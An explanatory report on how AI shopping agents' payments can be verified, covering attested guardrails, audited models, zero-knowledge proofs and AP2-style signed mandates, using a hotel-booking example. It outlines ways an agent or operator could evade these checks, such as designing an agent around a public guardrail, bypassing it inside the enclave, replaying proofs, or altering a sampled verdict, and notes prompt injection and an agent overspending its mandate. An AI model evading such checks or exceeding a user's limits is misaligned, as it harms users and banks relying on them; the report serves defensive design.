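In these tests, Llama Guard caught 54 of every 100 unsafe items, a recall of 0.54. The other 46 would pass, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Its precision was 0.59, so about 41 of every 100 items it flagged were safe. Loki's recall on false statements was higher, at 0.81, but it failed to recognize 39% of the true ones. The tests used chat messages and factual questions, so they don't measure how often a bank's refund or invoice checks would fail.

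Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can study its weaknesses and design the private agent to get past it. The financial assistant could then keep giving misleading advice and attach a valid proof to every answer. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

They reply that verifiers should insist on open-source guardrails that the community has agreed are best practice. The community would draw on research, shared benchmarks and organized attempts to break the guardrails, and casual users would rely on its judgment instead of reading code. (A later section discusses who might set such a standard for payments.) This requirement would stop a developer from choosing a useless guardrail, but anyone could still look for ways around a good one, since its code would also be public.

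Making a guardrail public may be a bigger problem for payments than for chat. A fraud classifier is less useful once fraudsters can download it and test ways to evade it, so operators have a reason to keep theirs private. Unless an auditor has inspected the private classifier, a counterparty can at most learn that the same unknown program ran each time.

The private agent could also interfere with the guardrail from inside the enclave. The platform measures f but not A, so if a flaw in f lets the agent run arbitrary commands, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer later load only prompts and other material that the computer can't execute. An operator whose agent depends on its own private code would then have to publish that code as part of the wrapper or do without it.

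Finally, Llama Guard did not run in the enclave. The wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter, an outside service that gives access to AI models, and acted on the answer. The measurement covers the code that made the request, but the verifier has to trust OpenRouter that Llama Guard produced the answer. The team accepts this and leaves verifiers to decide which outside services to trust. The prototype therefore does not fully solve the problem with operator-signed receipts, which name a model without showing that it ran.

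### Certifying a tested model instead

Proof-of-Guardrail does not measure how good a guardrail is. An earlier design, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), attests to test results. It puts an AI model, an auditor's test program and the test questions into a TEE. The TEE runs the test, signs a document that binds the score to hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the document in a transparency log, an append-only public record.

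Later, when a user sends a prompt, the TEE first checks that it has loaded the model from the published result. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, its score, the prompt and the response. The model's owner and the auditor both upload their material encrypted, so neither has to show it to the other. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder to train a model to pass the test.

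For the $385 room, Proof-of-Guardrail could show that a refund check ran on the booking, and Attestable Audits could show that the model behind the agent had, for example, scored 90% on a test of hotel cancellation terms. The bank couldn't learn from either statement whether the agent read this hotel's terms correctly. The test score would give it some idea of how likely a mistake was, if the test resembled real bookings. But a model's score doesn't show how an agent built on it will behave. ALICE's hidden instruction was in the prompt, and the same model could have passed an audit without that instruction.

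Jin and colleagues say the advantage of their approach is flexibility, since a developer can adopt a guardrail that others have tested without repeating a full audit. It also takes much less computation than an audit, at least when the models run outside the protected hardware. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, on ordinary processors inside a Nitro Enclave. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a 200-token answer would take nearly two minutes. A graphics processor produced 202 tokens per second.

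Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor. The team expects the overhead to fall to as little as five times with graphics processors that support confidential computing.

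### From a chat reply to a payment

In a chat, the person who verifies the proof wrote the question and is reading the answer, but a hotel that receives a booking from an agent has neither the question nor the answer. Jin and colleagues did not build a version for payments, so the requirements below are inferences from their design, with the hotel booking as the test case.

The hotel doesn't know x. Without the user's instruction, it can't recompute Hash(x, r), and the user may not want it to learn that the budget was $400. The wrapper could instead hash the instruction separately, together with a secret random number s, and put only that hash into the commitment:

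h = Hash(s, x)

d = Hash(h, checkout, result, challenge)

The operator would give the hotel h and the result of the refund check. The hotel already has the checkout and the challenge, so it could recompute d without seeing the instruction. If the user later disputed the charge, the user could give x and s to the bank, which would verify that they produce h. The user would have to receive s when the agent makes the purchase, because if only the operator kept it, the operator could prevent this check by losing it.

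Even then, x is only what reached the wrapper. The operator's servers usually carry the user's message to the enclave, and they could shorten "a refundable room for at most $400" to "a room for at most $400" on the way. In a chat, the user would notice that the hash didn't match, but the hotel doesn't have the original message to check against, so the change might be discovered only in a dispute. An instruction signed by the user, such as a signed mandate, would prevent this.

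The commitment must also include the checkout itself, because a hash of the sentence "Your room is booked" doesn't cover who charged how much for what. d would have to cover at least the merchant, the amount, the currency, the room and its cancellation terms. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, already has the merchant sign the checkout and uses a hash to tie the purchase mandate to it. If the wrapper committed to the same hash, the hotel could recognize its own offer. If the refund check had to read the signed checkout, and the checkout spelled out the terms, the check couldn't pass by reading only the hotel's general policy page.

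Gong would go further and bind the mandate, the budget, the policy version, the quote, the payment and the delivery receipt into one "evidence envelope". An attestation made before the payment can cover only the items that exist by then. For a hotel booking, evidence that the guest got the room has to come from another source.

An operator could also reuse a valid document. Suppose an agent books the same room at the same price on Monday and Tuesday, but the refund check runs only on Monday. The operator might attach Monday's document to both bookings. To prevent this, the hotel can send a random number with each checkout and accept only a document that contains it. AWS provides an optional field for this number, called a nonce. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document*, which covers a related product, explains that a nonce lets a service tell a live machine from an impersonator using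 an old document. A unique order number in the signed checkout could serve the same purpose.

The hardest requirement to meet is that somebody must refuse payments that arrive without a proof. A chat user can ignore an answer that lacks one, but a card payment without one still goes through because the hotel's processor and the user's bank don't check for it. An operator could therefore run the guardrail for some bookings, send the rest by a route that bypasses the enclave, and still show valid proofs for the ones it attested. A single hotel has little reason to turn away a paying guest over a missing proof, so the refusal would probably have to come from the card network, the bank or the system that holds the payment credential.

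### Systems that hold the payment until the check is done

Some companies make the credential usable only after the check passes. Turnkey, which manages keys for cryptocurrency wallets, runs its policy engine in one enclave and the program that signs transactions in another. The signing program accepts an authorization only if it carries the policy engine's signature. AWS writes that even an agent under an attacker's complete control couldn't move funds outside the policy, which can limit the type of asset, the recipient and the size of a transaction. According to AWS, Coinbase built a policy engine into the signing program that it runs in a Nitro Enclave.

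Turnkey can also issue a signed proof of each policy decision. The proof states the outcome and contains digests of the request and the customer's data. Turnkey's *Introducing Verifiable Policy Decisions* describes these proofs as optional for developers, so a counterparty can get one only if the developer has turned them on. The counterparty would also need to know which rules applied, because a policy that allows everything would produce equally valid proofs.

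This approach suits cryptocurrency because a blockchain rejects any transaction that isn't signed with the right key. If the key never leaves the enclave, no transaction can bypass the check. A card token doesn't offer this protection, because a copy kept outside the enclave might still work.

Instead, the party that receives the payment request can be the one to refuse it. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes a wallet controlled by a program on a blockchain. To accept a payment from the agent, the program would require either an attestation with each transaction or a key from an approved list of enclaves. A modified copy of the agent would fail this check, but the approved agent could pass it and still book the wrong room.

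Solv Labs has used Amazon's payment service for agents and settlement through Coinbase to build something closer to a full payment record. Duffy and Shadab sum up the rule in *Pay with confidence* as "no decision, no settlement". Each payment gets a signed record that binds together the policy, the result of the policy check, the attestation, a price for the risk and the settlement details. The whole process takes less than four seconds, including less than one second for the checks.

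This is the vendors' own account, written with AWS staff. They say the enclave runs the service that signs the record, while an outside company supplies the policy check with its own cryptographic proof. The enclave's signature alone wouldn't show that the check ran. They report payments that the system allowed or marked for review. Refusals had so far been tested only in unit tests, which run pieces of code in isolation. They say the record doesn't show that the agent's decision was wise, that the seller is solvent or that the policy is correct.

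A TEE can also protect the buyer from the seller. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in x402, a standard that lets software pay for web services with cryptocurrency. Under x402, a seller can take the money and never send the result, and in some cases can do the work and never get paid. Its design makes payment depend on the seller's service having run in a TEE.

Li and colleagues use an adaptor signature, an incomplete signature that becomes valid only when someone supplies a secret number. Anyone who sees both the incomplete and the completed signature can work out the secret. This exchange makes execution, payment and delivery succeed or fail together. Their prototype handled up to 2,875 requests per second, with a delay of around 350 ms. The method works for a service that consists of computation, such as a data lookup, but not for a physical service such as a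 hotel stay, which can't be carried out inside an enclave.

### Whom the verifier still has to trust

With Nitro Enclaves, the verifier first has to trust AWS. The AWS hypervisor measures the program, AWS certificates authenticate the signature, and AWS machines keep the enclave isolated. AWS states that it has no mechanism for its operators to access customers' virtual machines on the Nitro system, and the verifier has to trust that statement. On other platforms, a chip maker such as Intel or AMD vouches for the hardware.

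Jin and colleagues argue that this adds no new trusted party, because the developer already uses the cloud service. That is true for the developer, but the hotel and the bank never chose AWS, and a retailer that competes with Amazon might prefer an attestation from another company. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could run the same steps on several platforms and let each party decide which attestation to believe. However, a breach of any one platform could then leak the private data.

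The verifier also relies on the wrapper's code and on the expected measurement. If the measurement comes from the developer's website, a match shows only that the developer ran the program it built, which may differ from the published source code. Turnkey addresses this with reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces the same file, so anyone can build the program and compare the measurements. Before a new version goes live, several Turnkey employees each make this comparison, and only then contribute their shares of the master key.

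The check also depends on which measurement the verifier compares. Sahara AI's instructions mention only the measurement of the applications. The kernel and boot files are measured separately, and an altered kernel might interfere with a guardrail even if the guardrail's code is unchanged. A cautious bank would also compare the measurement of the whole image.

Attackers with physical access to a server are another risk. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), researchers showed in 2025 that such attackers can extract secrets from current Intel and AMD TEEs and in some cases forge attestations. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is not meant to withstand these attacks. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. AMD did release fixes for a separate flaw that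 also requires physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). RAND's guide still passes on one company's description of hardware enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access, which is too strong given these findings.

Who houses the server therefore matters a great deal when a payment is disputed. An operator that keeps the machine in its own office has the access and a motive to tamper with it. Ordinary attestation shows that the chip is genuine but not where it is or who looks after it.

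Sakurai proposes that the organization in charge of a machine sign a certificate for the chip's unique identifier. The verifier then compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. In a prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel hardware. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD offers cloud providers a special signing key. These schemes only help if the organization is honest and guards its machines well, so the bank would want a certificate from an established cloud provider, not from the operator. Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on protected hardware, but for AI models they require far more computation.

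## Proving that a spending rule was met, with zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Such a proof can show that a payment was within a spending limit, whichever program the operator used, whereas an attestation can show that a program for checking the limit ran.

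### Certificates of validity

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposed in June that agents attach such proofs to their actions. The proposal has four steps:

1. The policy's author writes the rule as a logical predicate, a formula that is either true or false for a given payment.
2. A compiler translates the predicate into polynomial equations.
3. The agent, or a program that works with it, proves that it knows values that solve the equations.
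4. The hotel or the bank verifies the proof and refuses the payment if verification fails.

The verifier doesn't have to trust the agent, see its code or run it again.

In Gabbay's translation, 0 stands for true and any positive number for false. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², which is 0 only when x and y are equal. "A and B" becomes the sum of the polynomials for A and B, because two non-negative numbers add up to 0 only if both are 0. "A or B" becomes the product of the two polynomials.

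Suppose the user allows only hotels 17 and 42 on a numbered list, and the room must be refundable. Let m be the hotel's number, and let r be 1 for a refundable room and 0 for any other. The rule becomes

(m − 17)² × (m − 42)² + (r − 1)² = 0

A refundable room at hotel 42 gives 0, but a non-refundable one, like the room in the running example, gives 1, so the agent couldn't produce a valid certificate for it.

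The method also covers rules that take several steps to calculate. In Gabbay's example of calculating powers, a table that claims 2² = 4 must also include the entries for 2¹ and 2⁰ from which the answer follows. A table with only the last entry fails, even though that entry is correct. A running total of an agent's spending could work in the same way.

A certificate contains the proof, the proposed action, the public data about that action, and identifiers for the policy, the compiler version and the approved settings of the proof system. In a dispute, the bank would need these identifiers to look up which rule the proof was about. Gabbay's paper sets out the mathematics but reports no working system or performance measurements.

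### The $400 cap as equations

A cap needs "at most", which is harder to write as an equation than "equals". Gabbay's notation includes a range check for this and leaves it to the compiler to build one. A common method uses binary digits. For a price of a whole dollars, the prover has to find nine digits, b₀ to b₈, that satisfy

400 − a = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄ + 32b₅ + 64b₆ + 128b₇ + 256b₈

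and, for each digit b,

b(b − 1) = 0

Only 0 and 1 solve the last equation. The sum can therefore be any whole number from 0 to 511 and nothing else.

For the $385 room, the difference is 15, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8. The first four digits are 1, the other five are 0, and all ten equations hold. For a $415 room, the difference is −15. No choice of zeros and ones adds up to a negative number, so the prover can't satisfy all ten equations.

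A price of −$50 would also satisfy these equations, since 400 + 50 is 450, which fits in nine binary digits. The prover should therefore show that a itself fits in nine binary digits too. If the $400 cap is expressed in cents, 16 binary digits are needed.

Proof systems also tend to do their arithmetic modulo a large prime p, so numbers start again from 0 after p − 1. If p were 521, −15 would be the same as 506, which has nine binary digits, and the $415 room would pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a recent proof system whose prime is about 2.1 billion. There −15 becomes a number far above 511, so the room fails. Solberg had to prove similar bounds for every equation in the system, because an equation that holds only modulo p would let a prover change the computation and still pass.

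### Hiding the price or the limit

The verifier can check the equations without seeing the digits by testing a polynomial at a random point. The prover encodes its values in the polynomial, commits to it with a hash, and then has to give the polynomial's value at that point. Two different polynomials of degree 20 agree at no more than 20 points, so if the point is chosen from two billion, a false claim has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of passing. Real systems choose from far more points. The prover can derive the random point from a hash of its own commitment, so the finished proof is a file that a bank can check offline. Random numbers mixed into the polynomial keep the answers from revealing the digits.

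The hotel already knows the price, a, but the user may want to hide the limit, since a hotel that knows the limit is $400 might charge $400. The user could sign a mandate that contains only Hash(s, L), where L is the limit and s is a secret random number. The prover then shows that it knows an s and an L that produce this hash, and that L − a can be written with nine binary digits. The hotel learns that $385 is within the limit, but not by how much.

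*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* proposes a wallet that would also hide the price. The wallet would prove that the user signed the mandate and that the price is within the limit, and a program on a blockchain would reject any payment without this proof. Hiding the price makes more sense on a public blockchain, where strangers can read the amounts, than at a hotel's checkout.

A refusal still reveals something about the spending limit. If a hotel could keep quoting new prices and see which ones the agent could prove were within the limit, it could find any whole-dollar limit below $512 in nine quotes by halving the range of possible limits each time.

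### Tying the proof to the booking

The equations don't check that *a*, the committed value, is the actual price of the room. An operator could charge $415 and attach a valid proof that 385 is at most 400. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of weakness the source-integrity gap, because the proof assumes that the committed value is true.

The remedy is to take the price *a* from the checkout that the merchant signed. A bank that holds the checkout can compare its price with the one in the proof. A card network that holds only the checkout's hash needs a longer proof, which shows that *a* is the price in the document with that hash. The limit must likewise come from the user's signed mandate, or the operator could choose its own. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes, with a proof of concept, tying each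 proof to one agent, one request, its context, a policy and a freshness value, so that nobody could reuse an old proof.

Proving facts about a hash takes much more work than proving that the cap was met. Solberg needs 5,344 values to prove one step of BLAKE3, a hash function that processes 64 bytes per step. A two-kilobyte checkout would take about 32 steps, or roughly 170,000 values, compared with ten for the cap. This is still a small job for a graphics processor, which can handle 65,536 such steps in 0.16 seconds, not counting the last part of the proof. Proofs of simple rules could probably fit within the time a checkout takes, although this estimate comes from a system built for something else.

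### Which rules fit

Zero-knowledge proofs work well for spending caps and lists of approved merchants. They also work well for expiry dates, because a date can be compared with a deadline just as an amount is compared with a cap, provided the time comes from a clock that the operator doesn't control. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) compiles similar inequalities for agents in general, such as a rule that an agent's clearance must be at least as high as the classification of the data it handles. According to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, the protocol was tested only in simulation.

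Proving that an agent stayed within a monthly budget is hard, even though the arithmetic is easy. The total is only right if the list of earlier payments is complete, and an operator can leave a payment out of its own records.

How hard it is to prove that a booking is refundable depends on how the hotel states its terms. A single equation is enough if the signed checkout has a yes-or-no "refundable" field, but if it has paragraphs about cancellation deadlines, a person or program has to interpret them first. Checking whether an invoice looks fraudulent is harder still, because nobody can write a formula for it.

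Gabbay also points out that a certificate doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the compiler is free of bugs. A mistake that turned "at most $400" into "at most $4,000" would produce valid proofs of the wrong rule.

### Proving what a model concluded

For checks that need judgment, the operator can instead prove that a particular model gave a particular verdict. It publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. For each payment, it then proves that the model with these weights produces this output from this input. The operator could keep a fraud classifier private, while an auditor could test it once and a bank could later confirm that the operator had used the same one.

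These proofs are difficult for large models because they have to account for every multiplication in the model. Solberg's prover commits to 117 billion values for one 4,096-token request to a model with 32.5 billion parameters.

Proving a run of a small model is already manageable. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a system that does this while keeping the model's weights private. According to Solberg, it takes 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor to prove a run of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a run piece by piece. Each proof is under 4 KB, and one type of piece takes about 6.3 seconds at the widths tested, none larger than that of the smallest GPT-2. A model that size may be enough for classifying fraud, but reading a hotel's terms reliably probably takes a larger one.

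Two systems released in November 2026 prove much larger ones. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Sable is Solberg's system. Each ran on a single graphics processor, and the checking times are for one processor core or thread. (A MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte.)

| System | Model and total parameters | Input | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
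|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 21 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 1 request of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 1 request of 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30.5 billion | 1 request of 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |

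FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second, far faster than the only earlier proof of the same model. That proof took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Part of the speed comes from the model using only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. But a payment that had to wait for its batch would still be delayed by nearly four minutes.

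By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of output, the model's most likely next word or piece of a word. That might be enough for a guardrail that reads an invoice and answers "allow" or "block", though it would be a serious restriction for a chatbot.

Sable covers the whole reply. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is negligible for a $385 room, but the proof takes a minute and a half, longer than a shopper will wait at the checkout. The proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so for now Sable suits openly published models. Storing a proof for each of a million payments would take about 140 terabytes.

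### The proved model and the served model

Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI software rounds slightly differently from run to run. The replacement performs slightly worse. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B scores 81.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original, and it picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. An operator that wants to prove its verdicts has to use this version for the actual check.

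Solberg measured it on Wikipedia text, exam questions and math problems, not on invoices or hotel terms. The proving time should carry over to payments because it doesn't depend on what the text is about. How often the converted model would misread a cancellation policy is unknown.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, objects that an operator who honestly runs the original model may be unable to prove its answers using a copy that uses whole numbers, because the two can give different answers. Song instead keeps the original model unchanged and proves a random sample of its computation. For a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, this took 450 seconds and produced an 8 MiB proof.

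Sampling detects an operator that swaps in a cheaper model, but it is poorly suited to payment verdicts. Under Song's default settings, just under half of the generated tokens may break the rules without the proof failing. An operator could take a long reply that ends in "block", change that one word to "allow", and stay well within that limit.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also checks only a sample. Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, a full proof system from 2024, takes 388 seconds for the same model. But the proof is about 3.4 MB and includes some of the model's weights.

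### Compared with hardware attestation

Attestation adds much less overhead when the model runs outside the enclave, as Llama Guard did in Proof-of-Guardrail, where the enclave added about a second to each request. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve uses about 72 times the GPU time of running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own whole-number model.

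Attestation's cost advantage narrows if the model itself has to run inside the protected hardware. The enclave that Schnabl and colleagues tested cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor, which is roughly Sable's overhead. If protected graphics processors become as cheap as Schnabl and colleagues expect, attestation will remain much cheaper.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the bank relies on the hash functions, the design of the proof system and the program that verifies the proofs. The advantage is that it doesn't have to trust a chip vendor or know where the operator keeps its machine.

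Anthropic's team proved the main security properties of FlashProve's design in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A cautious bank could instead use a slower verifier, written in Lean, which comes with a proof that it accepts only what the security theorem covers.

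Neither method shows that the model read the hotel's terms correctly, an objection that *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) raises against zero-knowledge proofs.

Attestation has one clear advantage in a dispute because the signed document includes the time. A zero-knowledge proof that a model answers "allow" for a certain input is valid even if the operator first ran the model after the user complained. To show that the check came before the payment, the operator could send the bank a hash of the input, the verdict and a secret random number on the day of the booking. An operator that skipped the check would have to guess the verdict, and it couldn't produce a valid proof later if it guessed wrong.

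The operator could then put off generating the proof until somebody disputes the payment, because a whole-number model gives the same answer every time it runs on the same input. If one payment in 1,000 were disputed, Sable's 6.4 cents would average less than a hundredth of a cent per payment, and no shopper would have to wait for a proof. The operator would have to keep the exact input and the version of the model it used until the dispute period ended.

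## Checking the user's limits at the merchant and the payment provider

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs let an outsider verify a check that the operator ran. The hotel and the payment provider can also check the purchase themselves if the user signs a set of limits before the agent starts shopping. Each can compare the purchase with those limits and refuse it if it breaks one. For the limits they can test, it then matters much less whether the operator's guardrail ran.

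Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) works this way. The first version, from September 2025, focused on purchases that the user approves on the spot. Version 0.2, from April 2026, sets out how an agent can buy while the user is away. At the same time, Google gave the protocol to an industry association for open standards, as it explains in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

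### Roles and mandates in AP2

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles.

| Role | In the hotel case | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The operator's agent | Finds the room, drafts the mandates and completes the purchase |
| Trusted surface | A confirmation screen on the user's phone | Shows the user the mandates and obtains consent |
| Credential provider | The wallet that holds the user's card | Checks that the agent may use the card and releases a payment token |
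| Merchant | The hotel | Signs the checkout and checks that the agent may buy this room |
| Merchant payment processor | The firm that handles the hotel's card payments | Checks that the token is meant for this checkout |

One company may play several roles. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent's provider that also supplies the confirmation screen or acts as the credential provider. If the hotel agent's operator were also the credential provider, it would check the user's spending limit itself, and only the processor and the card network could catch a false result.

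There are two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers what the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the processor and, where one is involved, the card network. Each can be open, meaning it sets limits, or closed, meaning it fixes one purchase. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. If they are about to leave, they sign open mandates, and the agent later signs closed ones that must stay within those limits.

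The merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price. Both closed mandates contain the hash of that signed checkout, so a thief can't attach a stolen Payment Mandate to a different cart. The payment provider can also tell which checkout it is paying for without learning what is in it. The hash covers the merchant's signature as well, and AP2 specifies a type of signature that includes randomness so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash.

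The agent can also hide parts of a mandate. If the user allows five hotels, the mandate contains a separate hash for each hotel's entry, which is mixed with a random number before hashing. The agent reveals only the entry for the hotel it is dealing with, and that hotel recomputes the hash. The hotel learns that it is on the list, but not which other hotels are. The confirmation screen may add decoy hashes so that the hotel can't tell how many others are on the list.

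A mandate's value as evidence depends on whose key signs for the user. In one model, an issuer that the verifier trusts gives the user a credential, and the user's device signs with it. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key after the user consents on the provider's screen. In the hotel case, that provider is the operator, so the bank would hold the operator's statement that the user agreed to these limits. AP2 requires the provider to prevent the agent from accessing this key. That protects the user from an agent that has gone wrong, but it doesn't help the bank if the operator is dishonest.

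### A purchase while the user is away

With AP2, the hotel booking from the running example would go as follows.

1. The user asks for a refundable room for at most $400. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. The confirmation screen shows both to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint. The signed mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
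3. The user leaves. The agent finds a room, and the hotel signs a checkout for $385.
4. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Each contains the hash of the hotel's checkout and the hash of the open mandate it relies on.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which tests the payment limits and releases a token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the hotel. The hotel compares the hash with its own latest checkout, tests the purchase limits and starts the payment.
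7. The processor verifies the Payment Mandates that come with the token, confirms that they belong to this checkout, and processes the payment.

The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts, which the next section covers. If a check fails, the party that ran it returns a signed error instead.

AP2 requires all of these checks to run in deterministic code, ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same input. This requirement guards against prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message manipulates the language model that reads it. AP2's designers consider prompt injection infeasible to prevent, so they treat every language model in the system as a potential attacker. A hotel may let an AI agent chat with customers' agents, but that agent must not decide whether a room fits the mandate. The confirmation screen can't use a language model at all.

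The same reasoning applies to the agent's signing key. The documentation suggests putting the key behind a small deterministic program that tests each closed mandate before signing it. The model can then submit a mandate for signing but can't sign it itself.

Open mandates should also last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task, as AP2 recommends. Those in AP2's examples expire after an hour.

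### What the limits can express

The main limits defined in version 0.2 are these. (The card network tests the payment limits too, if it takes part.)

| Limit | Who tests it first | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Merchant | The merchant is one of those the agent reveals from the list |
| Line items | Merchant | The checkout contains what the user asked for and nothing else |
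| Amount range | Credential provider | The amount is within the range and in the right currency |
| Allowed payees and payment methods | Credential provider | Both are on the user's lists |
| Recurrence | Credential provider | Enough time has passed since the last use, and uses remain |
| Budget | Credential provider | This payment plus all earlier ones stays within the total |

The $400 cap is in the Payment Mandate, so the hotel doesn't need to see it. This hides the cap from the hotel much more simply than a zero-knowledge proof would, although the credential provider still sees it. In AP2's example, however, the processor gets the Payment Mandates from inside the token, which passes through the hotel. The cap stays hidden from the hotel only if the hotel can't read that part of the token and doesn't act as its own processor.

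Even a simple spending cap can be misread. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so $400 is 40000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If the credential provider's software read 40000 as dollars, it would let the agent spend a hundred times what the user allowed.

Line items can be tricky to check when one item could satisfy more than one request. Suppose a user wants two rooms, one that may be a double or a twin and one that must be a double, and the checkout contains a double and a twin. A naive program might match the double to the first request, find that the twin doesn't suit the second, and reject a correct order. AP2 suggests treating the task as a maximum-flow problem, which standard algorithms can solve to find a complete matching whenever one exists. The total quantities in the request and the checkout must also be equal, so an unrequested breakfast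 package would make the check fail.

Enforcing a budget requires a record of earlier payments. A credential provider has its own record of the payments it approved, so it doesn't have to rely on the operator's records, which may be incomplete. But it can count only the payments that pass through it. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who allows $300 a month for groceries. The first three purchases fit within the limit, but a fourth exceeds it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, has drafted a shared service that would let payment companies register and look up a user's instructions.

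An agent could also try to use a single mandate twice. With the $400 mandate, it might book two hotels at $385 each, keeping each purchase under the cap. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting a mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. It permits credential providers, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates, but does not require them to. A bank that wants protection from the operator needs a credential provider that always rejects them.

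None of the limits covers refunds. The sample checkout in AP2's documentation does include a return policy, but only as text for people to read ("30-day returns"). There are two ways to add the user's condition. If the hotel sells its refundable rate under a separate item number, the mandate can allow only that number, though the agent would have to look it up before asking the user to sign. Alternatively, someone can define a new type of limit and an exact rule for testing it. A hotel whose software doesn't recognize the new type has to treat it as failed, and can then return an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the user back to approve the purchase in person. Either method could have stopped the $385 booking.

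However, only the hotel checks what the agent buys. The credential provider has a hash of the checkout but not the checkout itself, so it wouldn't notice if a hotel trying to fill an empty room accepted a booking that broke the user's condition. Someone verifying the mandates again in a dispute could still discover this from the signed checkout.

### Verifiable Intent and the Trusted Agent Protocol

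Mastercard and Visa each have a system with a similar purpose. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and released it on 5 March 2026. It is compatible with AP2 and builds its evidence in three layers, as Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes:

- The credential provider signs a statement that ties the user's identity and card to a key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
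- The user's device signs the limits and names the agent's key. This layer lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
- The agent signs the final purchase in two parts, one with the payment details for the card network and one with the checkout for the merchant. Both parts last about five minutes and contain the same checkout hash.

If the user is present and approves the exact purchase, the third layer is not used, and the second lasts only about 15 minutes. In either case, the user consents by signing with a key on their device, which the credential provider has vouched for. The operator can't sign for the user unless it also controls that key.

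Software can enforce limits on amounts, payees and merchants. A product's name, brand, color and size are included only for information, so the check would not stop an agent from buying the right brand of shoes in the wrong size unless the mandate listed the exact item. The same would be true of a hotel's refund terms.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) classes Verifiable Intent as an audit record that cannot prevent a payment, but Mastercard says verifiers test the enforceable limits when the purchase takes place. Both can be right, because the test prevents a payment only if the network or the merchant refuses payments that fail it.

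Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to help merchants tell approved agents from malicious bots. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its request to the merchant's website, and the merchant verifies the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reported that the agent can send three kinds of information: whether it wants to browse or buy, whether the customer already has an account with the merchant, and optional payment data. Merchants look up the agent in Visa's registry of approved agents. Many will probably leave this to the company that delivers their web pages, a service that Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes.

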